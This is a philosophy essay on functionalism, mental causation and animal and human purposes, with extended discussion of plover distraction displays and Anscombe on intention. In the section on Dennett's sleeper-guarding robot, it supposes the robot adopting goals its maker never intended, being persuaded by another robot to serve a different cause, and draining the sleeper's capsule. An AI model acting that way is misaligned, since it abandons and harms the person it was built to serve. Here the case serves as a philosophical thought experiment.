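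On Lewis's definitions, wanting a haircut is one state and believing that you want one is another, each with its own role. It seems possible to have either without the other. Lewis notes that we could define some states so that this is impossible. For example, we could stipulate that nothing counts as the belief that one is in pain if it ever occurs without pain. He takes no position on whether our ordinary concepts work like this, so we can't tell from functionalism alone how far to trust people's reports about their own minds.

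Functionalists disagree about whether a mental state is the role or the realiser. Lewis compares "pain" to "the winning number", which may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The word picks out whatever fills the role, so pain is a brain state in us and might be a state of a circuit in a robot. Putnam and others hold that pain is what we and the robot would have in common, namely the property of having some state that fills the role. (Lewis later wrote, in *Reduction of Mind*, that he didn't know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagree about what the word means.)

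### What a state does and what it is for

In functionalism, a state's "role" is what it causes, though functionalism is easily confused with the view that mental states have purposes. S2's role is to make the machine give a Coke for the next nickel. It would have the same role if nobody had designed the machine and a lightning strike had fused it together from scrap metal.

If hunger is whatever state is caused by lack of food and relieved by eating, your accidental double can be as hungry as you are too, even though its heart has no proper function on Millikan's account. The functionalist's roles, like Cummins's causal-role functions, do not depend on history.

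A purely causal definition has difficulty with states that fail to do what they normally do. Suppose tissue damage causes a state in a man with a head injury, as it causes pain in everyone else, but the state no longer makes him try to avoid the damage. It is unclear whether this is pain that is failing to work or a different state. Lewis could say that the state is pain if it fits most of the platitudes about pain, or if it is the state that fills the role of pain in most people. But we can't tell that anything has gone wrong by counting the platitudes that a state fits.

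In the 1980s Elliott Sober and William Lycan proposed versions of functionalism that reintroduced purpose. Sober pointed out that biologists don't count everything a heart does as its function, and argued that philosophers should be equally selective about mental states. On this view, pain is a state that is *supposed* to make us protect our bodies, even when it doesn't. Lycan thought that a state must play its role *for* the organism it belongs to. This would exclude accidental patterns such as those in the bucket, and might exclude other odd systems that happen to have the right causal structure.

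A drawback of the teleological versions is that the accidental double may have no mind, at least if purposes come from natural selection, and that is harder to accept than a heart with no function. The purely causal version seems to be enough to explain what someone did on a particular occasion. If Larry's desire for a haircut made him go to the barber, it did so however he came to have it. The teleological versions are more useful for explaining what it means for a desire or a belief not to work as it should.

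### The machine that looks up its answers

Dennett's intentional stance and functionalism usually agree about who has beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a case in which they seem to conflict. He asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and records them on tape.

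You type a sentence, A, and the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. You reply with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It can continue for an hour, and it will answer sensibly whatever you type. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

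He argues that the same method could in principle control a robot. If its eyes are cameras that record a grid of black and white dots, they could record only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. The programmers could list a sensible movement for each sequence. The robot would then act just as a person would in any situation.

Suppose you ask the machine why it is going to the shop, and it answers that it needs eggs. You ask whether it would still go if a neighbour brought some round, and it says no. In a person, a single desire for eggs would help to produce both answers, and without it both would probably have been different. In Block's machine, each answer is a separate entry on the tape, and a programmer could rewrite one without changing the others. No state of the machine does what a desire for eggs does, so a functionalist will say that it doesn't want eggs. Block explains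 in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism allows that a system could have all the right inputs and outputs without having the desire.

A robot that looks up its movements could pass every what-if test that we used on the charity donor. The tests are therefore good evidence of what moved someone only if she is a creature that can act for reasons.

### The puppet and the army

Christopher Peacocke described another case, in which a human-looking body has no brain and something far away controls it by radio. Suppose the controller is a person who makes the body walk to a tap and drink whenever a thirsty person would. We could predict the body's movements by assuming it wants water. But the state that moves it is the controller's desire to make the body look thirsty, and she may not be thirsty herself.

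If a surgeon moved your brain to another room and replaced the nerves with radio links, your thirst would still take your body to the tap, so distance alone isn't the problem. The problem in the controller's case is that the state moving the body has the role of a desire to put on a convincing performance, rather than the role of thirst.

Block mentions two similar cases. A two-way radio gives sensible replies when a sensible person is at the other end, but nobody credits the radio with them. And a robot might contain a small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the man works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and causes the robot to make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

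Functionalists can accept all these verdicts, but they have more trouble with a system that has the right organisation and strange parts. Block imagines a vast army of people connected to a robot body, each doing the job of one box in an enormous table that describes a human mind. If functionalism is true, the army and the robot together have beliefs, desires and pains, which many people find hard to believe, especially about pain. Lycan suggested requiring that the system also share much of our physiology, but Block objects that this would exclude intelligent Martians. The case seems weaker against functionalism about reasons, because it is less clear what a desire for eggs could be apart from what it does, whereas we have a strong sense of what pain is like.

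### Could the machine exist?

Dennett's main reply to Block was that the talking machine is practically impossible. Block reports the figures. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, then there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Each further sentence multiplies the number by 10<sup>15</sup>. Dennett therefore proposed that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion.

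Block answers that he needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also thinks Dennett's amendment concedes his point, because if a system's method matters, then whether it is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside it. Dennett also has to say whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion or only delay it. Our own brains may only delay it, and a cleverly compressed version of Block's machine might delay it long enough to get through a conversation.

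Block seems right about what it is to have a reason, and Dennett about what we can infer from behaviour. Nothing in our universe could look up sensible answers to everything we might say, so a system that keeps giving them must produce them in some other way. This is strong evidence that it has states that bear on many different answers, as beliefs and desires do. The evidence is much weaker after a short exchange. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to a program he had written to imitate a psychiatrist. The program worked by picking out keywords. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father.

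### What is left for the reason to do?

When Larry walks to the barber, events in his brain set off nerves that make his muscles move his legs. If these physical events are enough to make him go, what does his desire for a haircut add?

The worry is about which of a cause's properties bring about its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, not the meaning of the word she sings. Perhaps what Larry wants likewise makes no difference to how his legs move.

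The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the *exclusion argument*. Applied to Larry, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Wanting a haircut is not the same property as any physical property, since creatures with very different insides could want one.
2. Whenever someone wants a haircut, a physical state realises the want.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So Larry's leg movements have one, which includes the state that realises his want.
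4. An event that has a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless it has two independent causes, as when two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at once.
5. Larry's physical state and his want are not like the two gunmen.
6. Therefore, his physical state makes him go and his want does not.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the main weapon against philosophers who accept the first two premises, as many functionalists do. Kim thought it needed hardly any metaphysics. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes him as saying that the problem arises from "the very notion of causal explanation". If so, the problem is not limited to minds. A similar argument would show that being in S2 never causes a vending machine to release a Coke, because a lever or a circuit fully causes the release.

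Lewis can reject the first premise. On his view, Larry's want *is* the brain state that fills the role, so it causes whatever that brain state causes. But suppose a Martian also goes to Gus because he wants a haircut. We seem to be explaining both visits in the same way, and that explanation can't be about a brain state that only one of the customers has.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that the physical state produces the movement, but they think something can explain an event without producing it. In their example, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule strikes the glass and breaks a bond. The temperature of the water doesn't break the bond itself, but it explains the crack because it made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*, because a computer program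 similarly ensures that some event in the hardware will produce the result. Larry's desire for a haircut would explain his going in the same way, by ensuring that he has some physical state that takes him to the barber.

This shows why mentioning the desire is informative. If that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask, and we wouldn't learn this from an account of the first molecule's path. But the reply doesn't give the desire any causal power of its own. Kim objects that such properties look like "freeloaders", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, on the physical properties that do the actual causing.

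A bolder reply is that causes are whatever makes a difference to their effects. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red made the difference, rather than its being scarlet. Christian List and Peter Menzies use similar reasoning against the fourth premise. If Larry's want had been realised by a slightly different pattern of brain activity, he would still have gone to the barber. If he hadn't wanted a haircut, he would have stayed at home. So his want made the difference, rather than the exact pattern of brain activity.

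An opponent may object that we have changed two things at once. When we imagine Larry without the want, we also imagine his brain in a different state, and perhaps only the brain state matters. To isolate the want, the opponent says, we should remove it and keep everything physical the same, in which case Larry would surely still go. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answered a similar objection in 1987, while defending Davidson. They pointed out that the test would also count against the physical properties, because Larry would still go if he wanted a haircut but had different physical properties.

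Louise Antony replied that Davidson couldn't say this. He thought there were no strict laws about mental states, so he had no way of knowing what the want would cause without its physical properties. A functionalist is in a better position to say it, because a state that had no tendency to send Larry to the barber would hardly be a desire for a haircut. The functionalist can also question whether we could keep everything physical the same and remove the want. If Larry's physical organisation gives him a state with that role, anyone with exactly the same organisation has the want too.

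For the donor's belief to explain her gift, it has to have made a difference to what she did, and it can do that whichever cells were firing, although this will not satisfy someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect by some physical process, as a molecule does when it breaks a bond. If the soprano sings a different word at the same pitch and volume, the glass still breaks, because its breaking depends on the pitch and volume and not on what the word means. Whether Larry goes to the barber depends in the same way on what he wants. He still goes if his brain realises the same want in a different way, but he probably doesn't if he wants something else.

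## Whose purpose is it: the agent's or the designer's?

Larry's desire for a haircut explains why he goes to the barber, and the desire is clearly his. Dennett gives an example in which it is less clear whose purpose the behaviour serves. When a cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest, it first searches for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. This makes sense, since the chicks inside would compete with it for its adoptive parents' attention, but the newly hatched cuckoo surely has no idea why it is doing this.

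Dennett calls the point of the cuckoo chick's behaviour a *free-floating rationale*, which is a reason that explains why natural selection favoured a behaviour. Neither the creature nor anyone else needs to represent that reason. Long before any biologist noticed, cuckoos that got rid of the other eggs did better than cuckoos that left them.

A free-floating rationale is closely related to a selected-effect function. The function of rolling out the eggs is to remove competitors, and the rationale is the reason why removing them is advantageous. Dennett writes the plover's rationale as a soliloquy, a device he borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The imaginary bird reflects that it nests on the ground and can't defend its chicks once a predator finds them. This predator will soon find them unless something distracts it, and its wish to eat the parent might do that. Dennett thinks biologists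 should reason like this to see why the display works, but he doesn't suppose that plovers do.

Dennett thinks it is a matter of degree whether a rationale is also the animal's own. We can start by asking what the animal responds to. If a cuckoo chick would roll a pebble out of the nest as readily as an egg, and would do so even with more food than it could eat, then competition for food explains why cuckoos have this behaviour but isn't this chick's reason for doing it.

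### A vending machine in Panama

The purposes of an artefact seem to belong to the people who make or use it. Dennett's example is a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, and it accepts the coin. If a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q, we say the machine has made a mistake. This counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want it to detect quarters, not because of anything in the mechanism itself.

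Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines cannot distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. The machine works as it did before, but its mistake is now to accept US quarters, whereas in the United States it would have been to accept quarter-balboas.

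Dennett thinks the meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa depends on how the machine got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then it gets the first one right. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and it acquires the new function only when someone sees that it is useful and starts using it. Q has the same causes and effects in both cases, so we can't tell from Q's causal role alone what would count as an error.

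Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine and say it has only *derived intentionality*. Like the sentences in an encyclopedia, its states are about something only because people use them in a certain way. Many, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, think human thoughts have *original intentionality*, which doesn't come from anyone else's purposes. Dennett thinks our thoughts have only derived intentionality, like the machine's state Q.

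### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You plan to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and you need something to protect the capsule and supply it with energy. A fixed building would be useless if someone decided to put a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot and climb inside.

Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger, and deal with robots that guard other sleepers and want the same fuel. It may spend a century on goals that you never thought of, and some of these might be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

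Those who believe in original intentionality have to say that this robot never really decides or plans anything, because all its purposes derive from yours. Dennett replies that we are in the same situation. On Dawkins's account, natural selection built our bodies as "survival machines" for our genes, so our purposes would derive from the interests of our genes. Yet we can ignore those interests and pursue goals of our own. Dennett concludes that if this is only derived intentionality, then no one has any other kind.

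The obvious objection is that you really want to wake up in 2401, whereas genes don't want anything. Dennett raises this himself, asking how "the literal" could "depend on the metaphorical". He answers that natural selection is sensitive to reasons without representing them, and that its intentionality is as real as ours. A critic can still reply that the two cases differ, because selection has no purposes from which ours could derive.

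We can say whose purpose the robot is acting on without settling this dispute. A girl may want to play the piano only because her mother brought her up to want it, but the desire is still her own. Similarly, suppose the robot has adopted its new cause and is draining the power from your capsule. Your purpose explains why the robot exists, but to predict what it will do next, we need to know its present goals, which are now opposed to yours. Whether the robot has goals in the full sense that people do depends on what happens inside it, and your having built it doesn't show that it has none.

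### What the broken-wing display is for

We can therefore ask why natural selection favoured the plover's broken-wing display, and separately ask what, if anything, a displaying bird wants.

de Framond and colleagues approached the first question by comparing species. They found reports of the display in 285 species, belonging to 172 genera and 52 families, and matched each species with a close relative for which they found no report. Then they tested 16 features that might go with the display. Eight of them did, though not always in the direction the researchers had predicted.

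| Feature | Where they expected the display | Where they found it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Far from the equator, where long days give predators more time to search | As expected |
| Nest cover | Nests with little cover | As expected |
| Incubation | Short incubation, which is typical where predators take many nests | As expected |
| Parents on the eggs | One rather than two | As expected |
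| Habitat | Open country | Dense vegetation |
| Chicks | Chicks that can soon leave the nest | Chicks that hatch helpless |
| Mobbing of predators | Species that do not mob | Species that do |
| Broods in a season | One | More than one |

The first three results fit the idea that the display protects the brood from predators that hunt by day. But only four of the 16 predictions succeeded, and species with no reported display may not have been watched closely enough. People who watch a species closely are also more likely to see it mob a predator, which could account for part of the surprising result about mobbing. Perhaps the strongest evidence in the study is that the display occurs in so many distantly related families, since a behaviour that evolved repeatedly and puts the parent at risk probably does something useful.

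A more direct test is whether birds that display more lose fewer nests. Gómez-Serrano and López-López (2017), in *Deceiving predators*, monitored 327 nests of the Kentish plover on three beaches in eastern Spain. An observer walked straight towards a nest from 150 metres away, stood beside it for two minutes, and scored each parent's response. An absent bird scored 0, and one that lay on the ground within ten metres, beating its wings or keeping still as if exhausted, scored 6.

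Among the 225 nests with complete records, those whose females took greater risks survived better. The coefficient for the female's highest score was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). On the scale such models normally use, each extra point multiplies the odds that a nest will survive another day by about 1.7. A nest with a 97% chance of surviving each day has about a 39% chance of lasting the 31 days from the first egg to hatching. If its female scored one point higher, those chances would be about 98.2% and 57%.

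This is a large difference, but the display may not have caused all of it. A female in good condition might both take more risks and look after her eggs better. More than a third of the failed nests failed because the parents deserted them, so a high score might partly show how committed the female was. The main predators were hedgehogs and gulls, but plovers seldom display at other birds. Using the highest score is also a problem because a nest that lasted longer could receive more visits, giving the female more chances to score highly. But nests also did better when the female reacted strongly on a larger share of the visits, which the number of visits can't easily explain.

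The timing of the display also fits its supposed function. According to the Stanford University essay, birds perform the riskiest displays when they have invested most in their young. The display therefore probably protects eggs and chicks, and natural selection probably favoured it for this reason.

### What the plover wants

Carolyn Ristau, who studies animal minds, took up the second question after hearing Dennett speak at a workshop. She recalls him remarking that birds that feign injury are simply performing innate responses, without purpose or deception. She used his intentional stance to test this claim.

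Dennett grades hypotheses about animals by *order*. On a zero-order hypothesis, the plover responds to the intruder but has no beliefs or desires. On a first-order hypothesis, it wants the intruder to move away from its young. On a second-order hypothesis, it has beliefs or desires about the intruder's beliefs or desires. For example, it might want the intruder to believe that the plover's wing is broken.

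Ristau tested the first-order hypothesis. She reasoned that a plover trying to lead an intruder away should display in a suitable direction, keep watching the intruder, and change its behaviour if the intruder doesn't follow. On Metompkin Island, Virginia, a person walked about near the eggs or chicks of piping plovers while an observer filmed the birds. The person sometimes followed a displaying bird and sometimes ignored it. Ristau would have preferred a natural predator, but people rarely see such encounters, and her remote-controlled stuffed raccoon had technical trouble on the beach.

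| What Ristau looked for | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Following the display would have taken the person farther from the young | 44 of 45 |
| A bird that flew to a new position before displaying flew closer to the person | 13 of 13 |
| That flight also took it nearer the centre of the person's view | 11 of 13 |
| When the person did not follow, the bird stopped displaying and approached again | 17 of 31 |
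| When the person did not follow, the bird continued or intensified the display | 9 of 31 |
| When the person did not follow, the bird went to its chicks or elsewhere, or the observer was uncertain | 5 of 31 |
| When the person followed, the bird approached again | 0 of 5 |

Photographs and video also showed birds looking back over their shoulders at the person while displaying.

These results count strongly against one zero-order hypothesis, that the display is a kind of convulsion produced by conflicting urges, with no particular direction. A convulsing bird wouldn't move away from its nest so regularly, and a bird that was simply trying to escape wouldn't fly towards the person first.

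The evidence that plovers respond to being followed is weaker. The birds returned in 17 of the 36 cases, but in none of the five in which the person followed. If the returns fell at random, the chance of this would be about 3%. But that calculation treats the cases as independent, and if a few birds supplied many of them, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Another worry is that Ristau can count two opposite responses in favour of her hypothesis. When nobody follows, a bird that stops displaying and comes back may be trying again, and a bird that carries on may be trying harder. But the bird that carries on may also not have noticed that nobody is following.

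Using people as intruders creates another difficulty, because a bird may treat a person differently from a fox. Plovers on Metompkin, where people seldom landed, were much more easily alarmed than those on busy Long Island beaches, so the birds' experience of people affects how they respond. Gómez-Serrano and López-López argue that birds have general responses to threats, which would make people reasonable substitutes. They may be right, but Ristau's experiment doesn't test this.

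Veit, in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, accepts Ristau's results as strong evidence of purposeful and conscious control. He also quotes Ristau's story about a plover that had lost part of her clutch. When a dog came along the shore, the plover flew just in front of it until the dog followed her into the sea, then circled back to her nest while the dog stood soaked. She did the same on another day, though the dog did not go as far in.

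This story gives a strong impression that the plover knew what she was doing. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, reminds us how easily we get such impressions. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people ascribed intentions even to triangles and circles moving in a film. Heyes also complains that although Dennett agrees that we shouldn't describe all animal behaviour in intentional terms, he doesn't explain how to recognise the exceptions.

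Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that we can't interpret isolated episodes, because we need to see how an animal responds to a whole class of situations. Part of the difficulty, which Bennett (1991) describes in *How to read minds in behavior*, is that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. The plover may have wanted the dog in the sea, or she may have been flying away from her nest and the sea was on that side.

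### A simpler rule

Could a bird that wanted nothing produce Ristau's results? Suppose it follows two rules.

1. If a large animal is near the nest but not near you, go closer to it.
2. If it is near you, trail a wing and move away from the nest.

This bird would fly towards the person and then display in the right direction. If the person ignored it, the distance between them would grow until the first rule brought the bird back. If the person followed, the distance would stay short and the bird would not return. The two rules therefore predict every main pattern in the table, including the zero out of five.

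We would need further rules for other things plovers do. In another of Ristau's experiments, two people in different clothes walked past a nest at a distance. Then one of them walked up to the nest and stood over it, usually about twice. When both walked past at a distance again, the plovers were more agitated by the person who had approached. In the same series of experiments, plovers gave the broken-wing display in only 40% of approaches to nests with eggs. Killdeer, close relatives of the piping plover, seldom display at a cow, which doesn't eat eggs but may tread on them. They may lunge at its face instead, making it swerve. If a bird responds differently to different dangers, and each response tends to keep its eggs safe, Bennett's unity condition begins to favour a single want over a list of rules.

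Other evidence favours the rules. Davis, in *Evolution of Distraction Display Behavior in Birds*, reports an observation from Nolan's study of prairie warblers. A parent displayed when Nolan banded its chicks at the nest, but stopped when he carried them to the next territory. If the parent wanted to protect its chicks, it should have had just as much reason to display there. Perhaps the nest, rather than danger to the chicks, sets off the display. But the warbler may have lost track of its chicks or been unwilling to enter its neighbour's territory, and what is true of warblers may not be true of plovers.

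A better experiment would make the display backfire by having the person always walk in the opposite direction to the displaying bird. A plover that moved away from its nest would then send the person towards the eggs. If the plover wants the person to leave, it should learn after a few attempts to do something else, whereas a bird with only the two rules would keep endangering its eggs.

Failure would not prove that plovers have no such want. Heyes and Dickinson accept that we can't test an ascription of belief in isolation, because we can always save it by changing our other assumptions. Perhaps, for example, the plover wants the person to leave but can't work out how the person is responding. We would learn more from success, since neither rule would lead the bird to change.

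### The bird that forgets to limp

When nobody follows it, the plover returns by walking or flying normally. Ristau calls this perplexing, because an injured bird couldn't do it. If the plover wanted others to think it was hurt, we would expect it to keep up the pretence, as a footballer feigning injury does in front of the referee.

The normal gait is evidence against the second-order hypothesis. If the plover wanted the intruder to believe that its wing was broken, it would have a reason to keep up the act. It would have no such reason if it only wanted the intruder to follow it, so the bird's return is consistent with the first-order hypothesis. Predators may still follow the bird because it looks injured, in which case deception is part of the rationale for the display but not part of what the bird intends.

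Ristau has some evidence that plovers notice where people direct their attention. Plovers stayed off their nests longer when a passer-by looked towards the dunes where the birds were nesting than when the passer-by looked out to sea. But she points out that the person's head and body also faced different directions. The birds may have responded to that, without any idea of what the person could see.

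Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that a creature with such limited abilities could have reasons of its own. She thinks an animal can be rational within a particular context without having concepts that it can apply anywhere. For the reasons to be its own, it must be able to make mistakes, and what it does must depend on how those reasons combine with its other states, not on any single state. A plover might therefore want an intruder to leave its nest, and act sensibly on that want, but be unable to use the same intelligence to find food. This seems the most reasonable interpretation of Ristau's plovers, though the evidence for it is modest. There is little evidence that the birds intend to deceive anyone.

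### Does learning make the purpose the animal's own?

Fred Dretske wanted a sharper division between free-floating rationales and an animal's own reasons. He thought that an animal acts for a reason only if the meaning of some state inside it helps to explain what it does. A state that has a meaning can cause behaviour even if its meaning is irrelevant, just as the sound of a soprano's word can break a glass whatever the word means.

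Dretske's solution was to appeal to learning. Take one of Ristau's plovers that has become alarmed by a person in particular clothes, and suppose that a certain brain state occurs whenever it sees those clothes. At first the state has no special effect, but after the person stands over the nest, it causes alarm. It has come to do so *because* it indicates that this person is near. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why the bird now reacts as it does.

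Dretske concluded that beliefs and desires explain only behaviour that an individual has learned. On this view, the plover could have a reason for being alarmed at that person but not for trailing its wing, which is innate. The robot that guards the sleeper would have no original intentionality when first built, but it could acquire some by learning from its environment. Dretske accepted that his view ruled out innate beliefs.

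Dennett replies that natural selection is also a process of trial and error. If a state can get its meaning from what it indicated earlier in a bird's life, an innate state should be able to get its meaning from what it indicated in the bird's ancestors. Dennett also endorses Fodor's objection that nothing marks the end of training. While the plover is still learning, its alarm at a stranger in similar clothes may help give the state its meaning, but once it has learned, the same alarm is supposed to be a mistake.

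Dennett seems right that learning is not the only source of meaning, but it does affect whose purpose is at work. If the person in the alarming clothes becomes harmless, this plover can stop reacting to her within its own lifetime, as other plovers have stopped reacting to walkers on Long Island, whereas natural selection can change only later generations.

But learning isn't sufficient. A cat that has learned to press a latch may press it out of habit even when the door is already open, which suggests that it isn't doing so to get out. Learning doesn't seem necessary either, since a newborn animal can presumably be hungry. It matters more whether the animal's behaviour now depends on what that behaviour will achieve and on whether the animal still wants that result.

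### Which effect did selection favour?

Any appeal to the rationale of selection assumes that selection favoured a trait for one effect rather than another, an assumption Fodor questioned. Suppose that nearly all the small, dark, moving things in a certain pond are flies, and that frogs that snapped at them left more young. Did natural selection favour snapping at flies, or snapping at small, dark, moving things? The same frogs survive on either description. But the answer seems to matter when a frog swallows a lead pellet. Its eye has misled it if selection favoured snapping at flies, but has worked perfectly if selection favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things.

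Dennett thinks that if two accounts of a function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct, and that the same is true of the meaning of a thought. Fodor found this unacceptable for thoughts and later used the same difficulty to argue against natural selection. A frog breeder could have flies in mind and not dark specks, but natural selection has nothing in mind, so Fodor asked how it could favour one of two properties that always occur together.

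The best reply is that two effects can always occur together without both making a difference to survival. Hearts have always thumped as well as pumped, but our ancestors needed only the pumping to stay alive. Elliott Sober describes this as selection *of* organs that thump but selection *for* pumping, which can be true without any mind picking out the pumping.

Smallness, darkness and movement triggered the frog's snapping, and the frog survived because the things it snapped at were food. This explains why snapping spread, though it doesn't settle whether the signal from the eye means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". Fodor's problem therefore seems much more serious for theories of what a frog's states mean than for theories of what its behaviour is for.

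This reply also bears on whether we need to describe natural selection in intentional terms. Dennett thinks that anyone who talks about functions must treat selection as if it recognised reasons. One of his arguments starts from the fact that replacing a term with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but he didn't wonder whether Scott was Scott, although Scott was the author. Philosophers often treat this failure of substitution as a sign that we are talking about a mind. Dennett finds a similar failure in biology, since selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, although hearts do both.

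Alexander Rosenberg had used the same test to argue that molecules do not have intentional states. Biochemists write that an enzyme "corrects its own errors", but the statement stays true if we replace one accurate description of what the enzyme acts on with another. Dennett agrees about the enzyme, but says that such a replacement can make a statement false when it is about the process of selection that produced the enzyme. The same can happen in ordinary causal explanations, however. The soprano's glass broke because of the pitch of her singing and not the words, but this does not show that the glass recognised a reason to break.

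Dennett concedes that we could describe natural selection without intentional language, but he thinks the result would be cumbersome and would miss important patterns. Yet "Plovers that led foxes away left more young" avoids intentional language and is not cumbersome. Phrases like "what Mother Nature had in mind" are harmless as shorthand, provided that nobody takes them literally or concludes that the plover had the thought.

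### Two mistakes

Writers often attribute intentions to an animal that go beyond the evidence. An article in The Scientist describes a killdeer that "began to lie through its beak", and says that birds give the display in the hope that predators will see an easy meal instead of the nest. The language is playful, but taken literally it implies that the killdeer has hopes about what a predator will see, when the evidence supports at most a wish that the predator would go somewhere else.

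Dennett made the opposite mistake at the workshop, if Ristau remembers his remark correctly. He inferred from the display being innate that the bird has no purpose. The wing movement may well be innate, but where the bird goes before starting the display and what it does if nobody follows are separate questions, which Ristau could answer only by watching.

Both mistakes are easier to see in human appetite. People like sweet things, probably because ancestors who sought them out got more energy. Suppose a man buys a diet cola because he knows it contains almost no energy. His liking for sweetness fails to do what natural selection favoured it for, but he gets just what he wanted. If he wanted energy deep down, we would expect him to prefer ordinary cola at the same price, and he doesn't.

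He really wants the drink, even though his taste for sweetness is an evolved mechanism. If the first shop has run out, he walks to another. If he learns that the sweetener gives him headaches, he buys water. He goes to the second shop because he wants the drink, and natural selection explains why people have desires like his.

Sometimes the agent's purpose and the function are the same. A cyclist close to collapse halfway up a mountain wants sugar for its energy, and would not choose a diet cola. A patient who has lost her appetite may force down a bowl of soup to keep up her strength. Her appetite no longer gets her to eat, so she eats deliberately, for a reason she can give if asked.

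## What a person does in stating an intention or reason

A patient who tells the nurse that she is eating soup to keep up her strength may be reporting something she knows directly. She may also be interpreting her own behaviour, much as the nurse could, or committing herself to finishing the bowl, or showing the nurse that she is being sensible. Philosophers and psychologists have defended each of these accounts, and they disagree about how far we can use what people say to explain what they do.

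A resignation letter is a good test case because it usually states both an intention and a reason. Suppose Hannah does the accounts for a company that services boilers. In May she gives her manager a letter saying that she will leave on 30 June and that she is resigning because the company overcharges its older customers. She has known about the overcharging for a year. Three weeks before she wrote the letter, the company gave a colleague the promotion she wanted. Either fact could have led her to resign, and she may be sincere in mentioning only the overcharging.

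### Knowledge without observation

You can usually tell whether your knee is bent without looking. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) calls this non-observational knowledge. Anscombe thought we can sometimes know the cause of a movement in the same way, as when someone says what made her jump. By contrast, if your leg jerks as you fall asleep, you know without looking that it moved, but not why.

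Anscombe held that we know our own intentional actions without observation. She identified these actions by whether the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to them, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent answers "I didn't know I was doing that", or "I knew, but only because I noticed". In one of her examples, a man pumping water also clicks out a rhythm with the pump handle. If he finds out about the rhythm by hearing it, he isn't clicking it out intentionally. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), suggests why it matters how he knows. A man who pumps to fill a cistern knows that he is pumping through having chosen it as a means to his aim. If he had to watch his arms to find out, pumping would not be something he had chosen.

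According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe compared practical thought to a shopping list, and other thought to a list of what is in the shopper's basket. She imagined a man going round the shops with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man's list includes butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

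Hannah's statement that she will leave on 30 June is like the shopping list. If she is still at her desk in July and hasn't changed her mind, the error is in what she has done. If a colleague had predicted that she would leave, the error would be in his prediction.

People can still be wrong about what they are doing. Xu finds three claims in Anscombe: that someone acting intentionally knows what he is doing, that he knows it without observation, and that this knowledge is practical. The first is the most doubtful. Frey (2016) reports in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good* that many philosophers think people commonly do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. Davidson's well-known example is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies, and doubts that he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he made them intentionally without knowing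 that he was making them.

Anscombe's defenders could retreat to the claim that the agent knew he was trying. But John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that Anscombe was concerned with knowledge of what is actually happening, so the agent has this knowledge only if she is really doing what she says she is doing. If Hannah says that she is emailing her resignation while the server is rejecting it, she doesn't know that she is emailing it, even though the failure is in the performance. Anscombe's shopping list example shows what to correct when words and actions don't match, but it doesn't show that they always match.

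The comparison is less helpful with Hannah's reason. Some reasons are further intentions. If she had written that she was leaving to train as a nurse, we could treat this as another item on her list. But "because the company overcharges its older customers" isn't a plan. Suppose she would have stayed if she had got the promotion, and the overcharging made no difference to her. She would then have to correct the sentence, because nothing she could do about her resignation would make it true.

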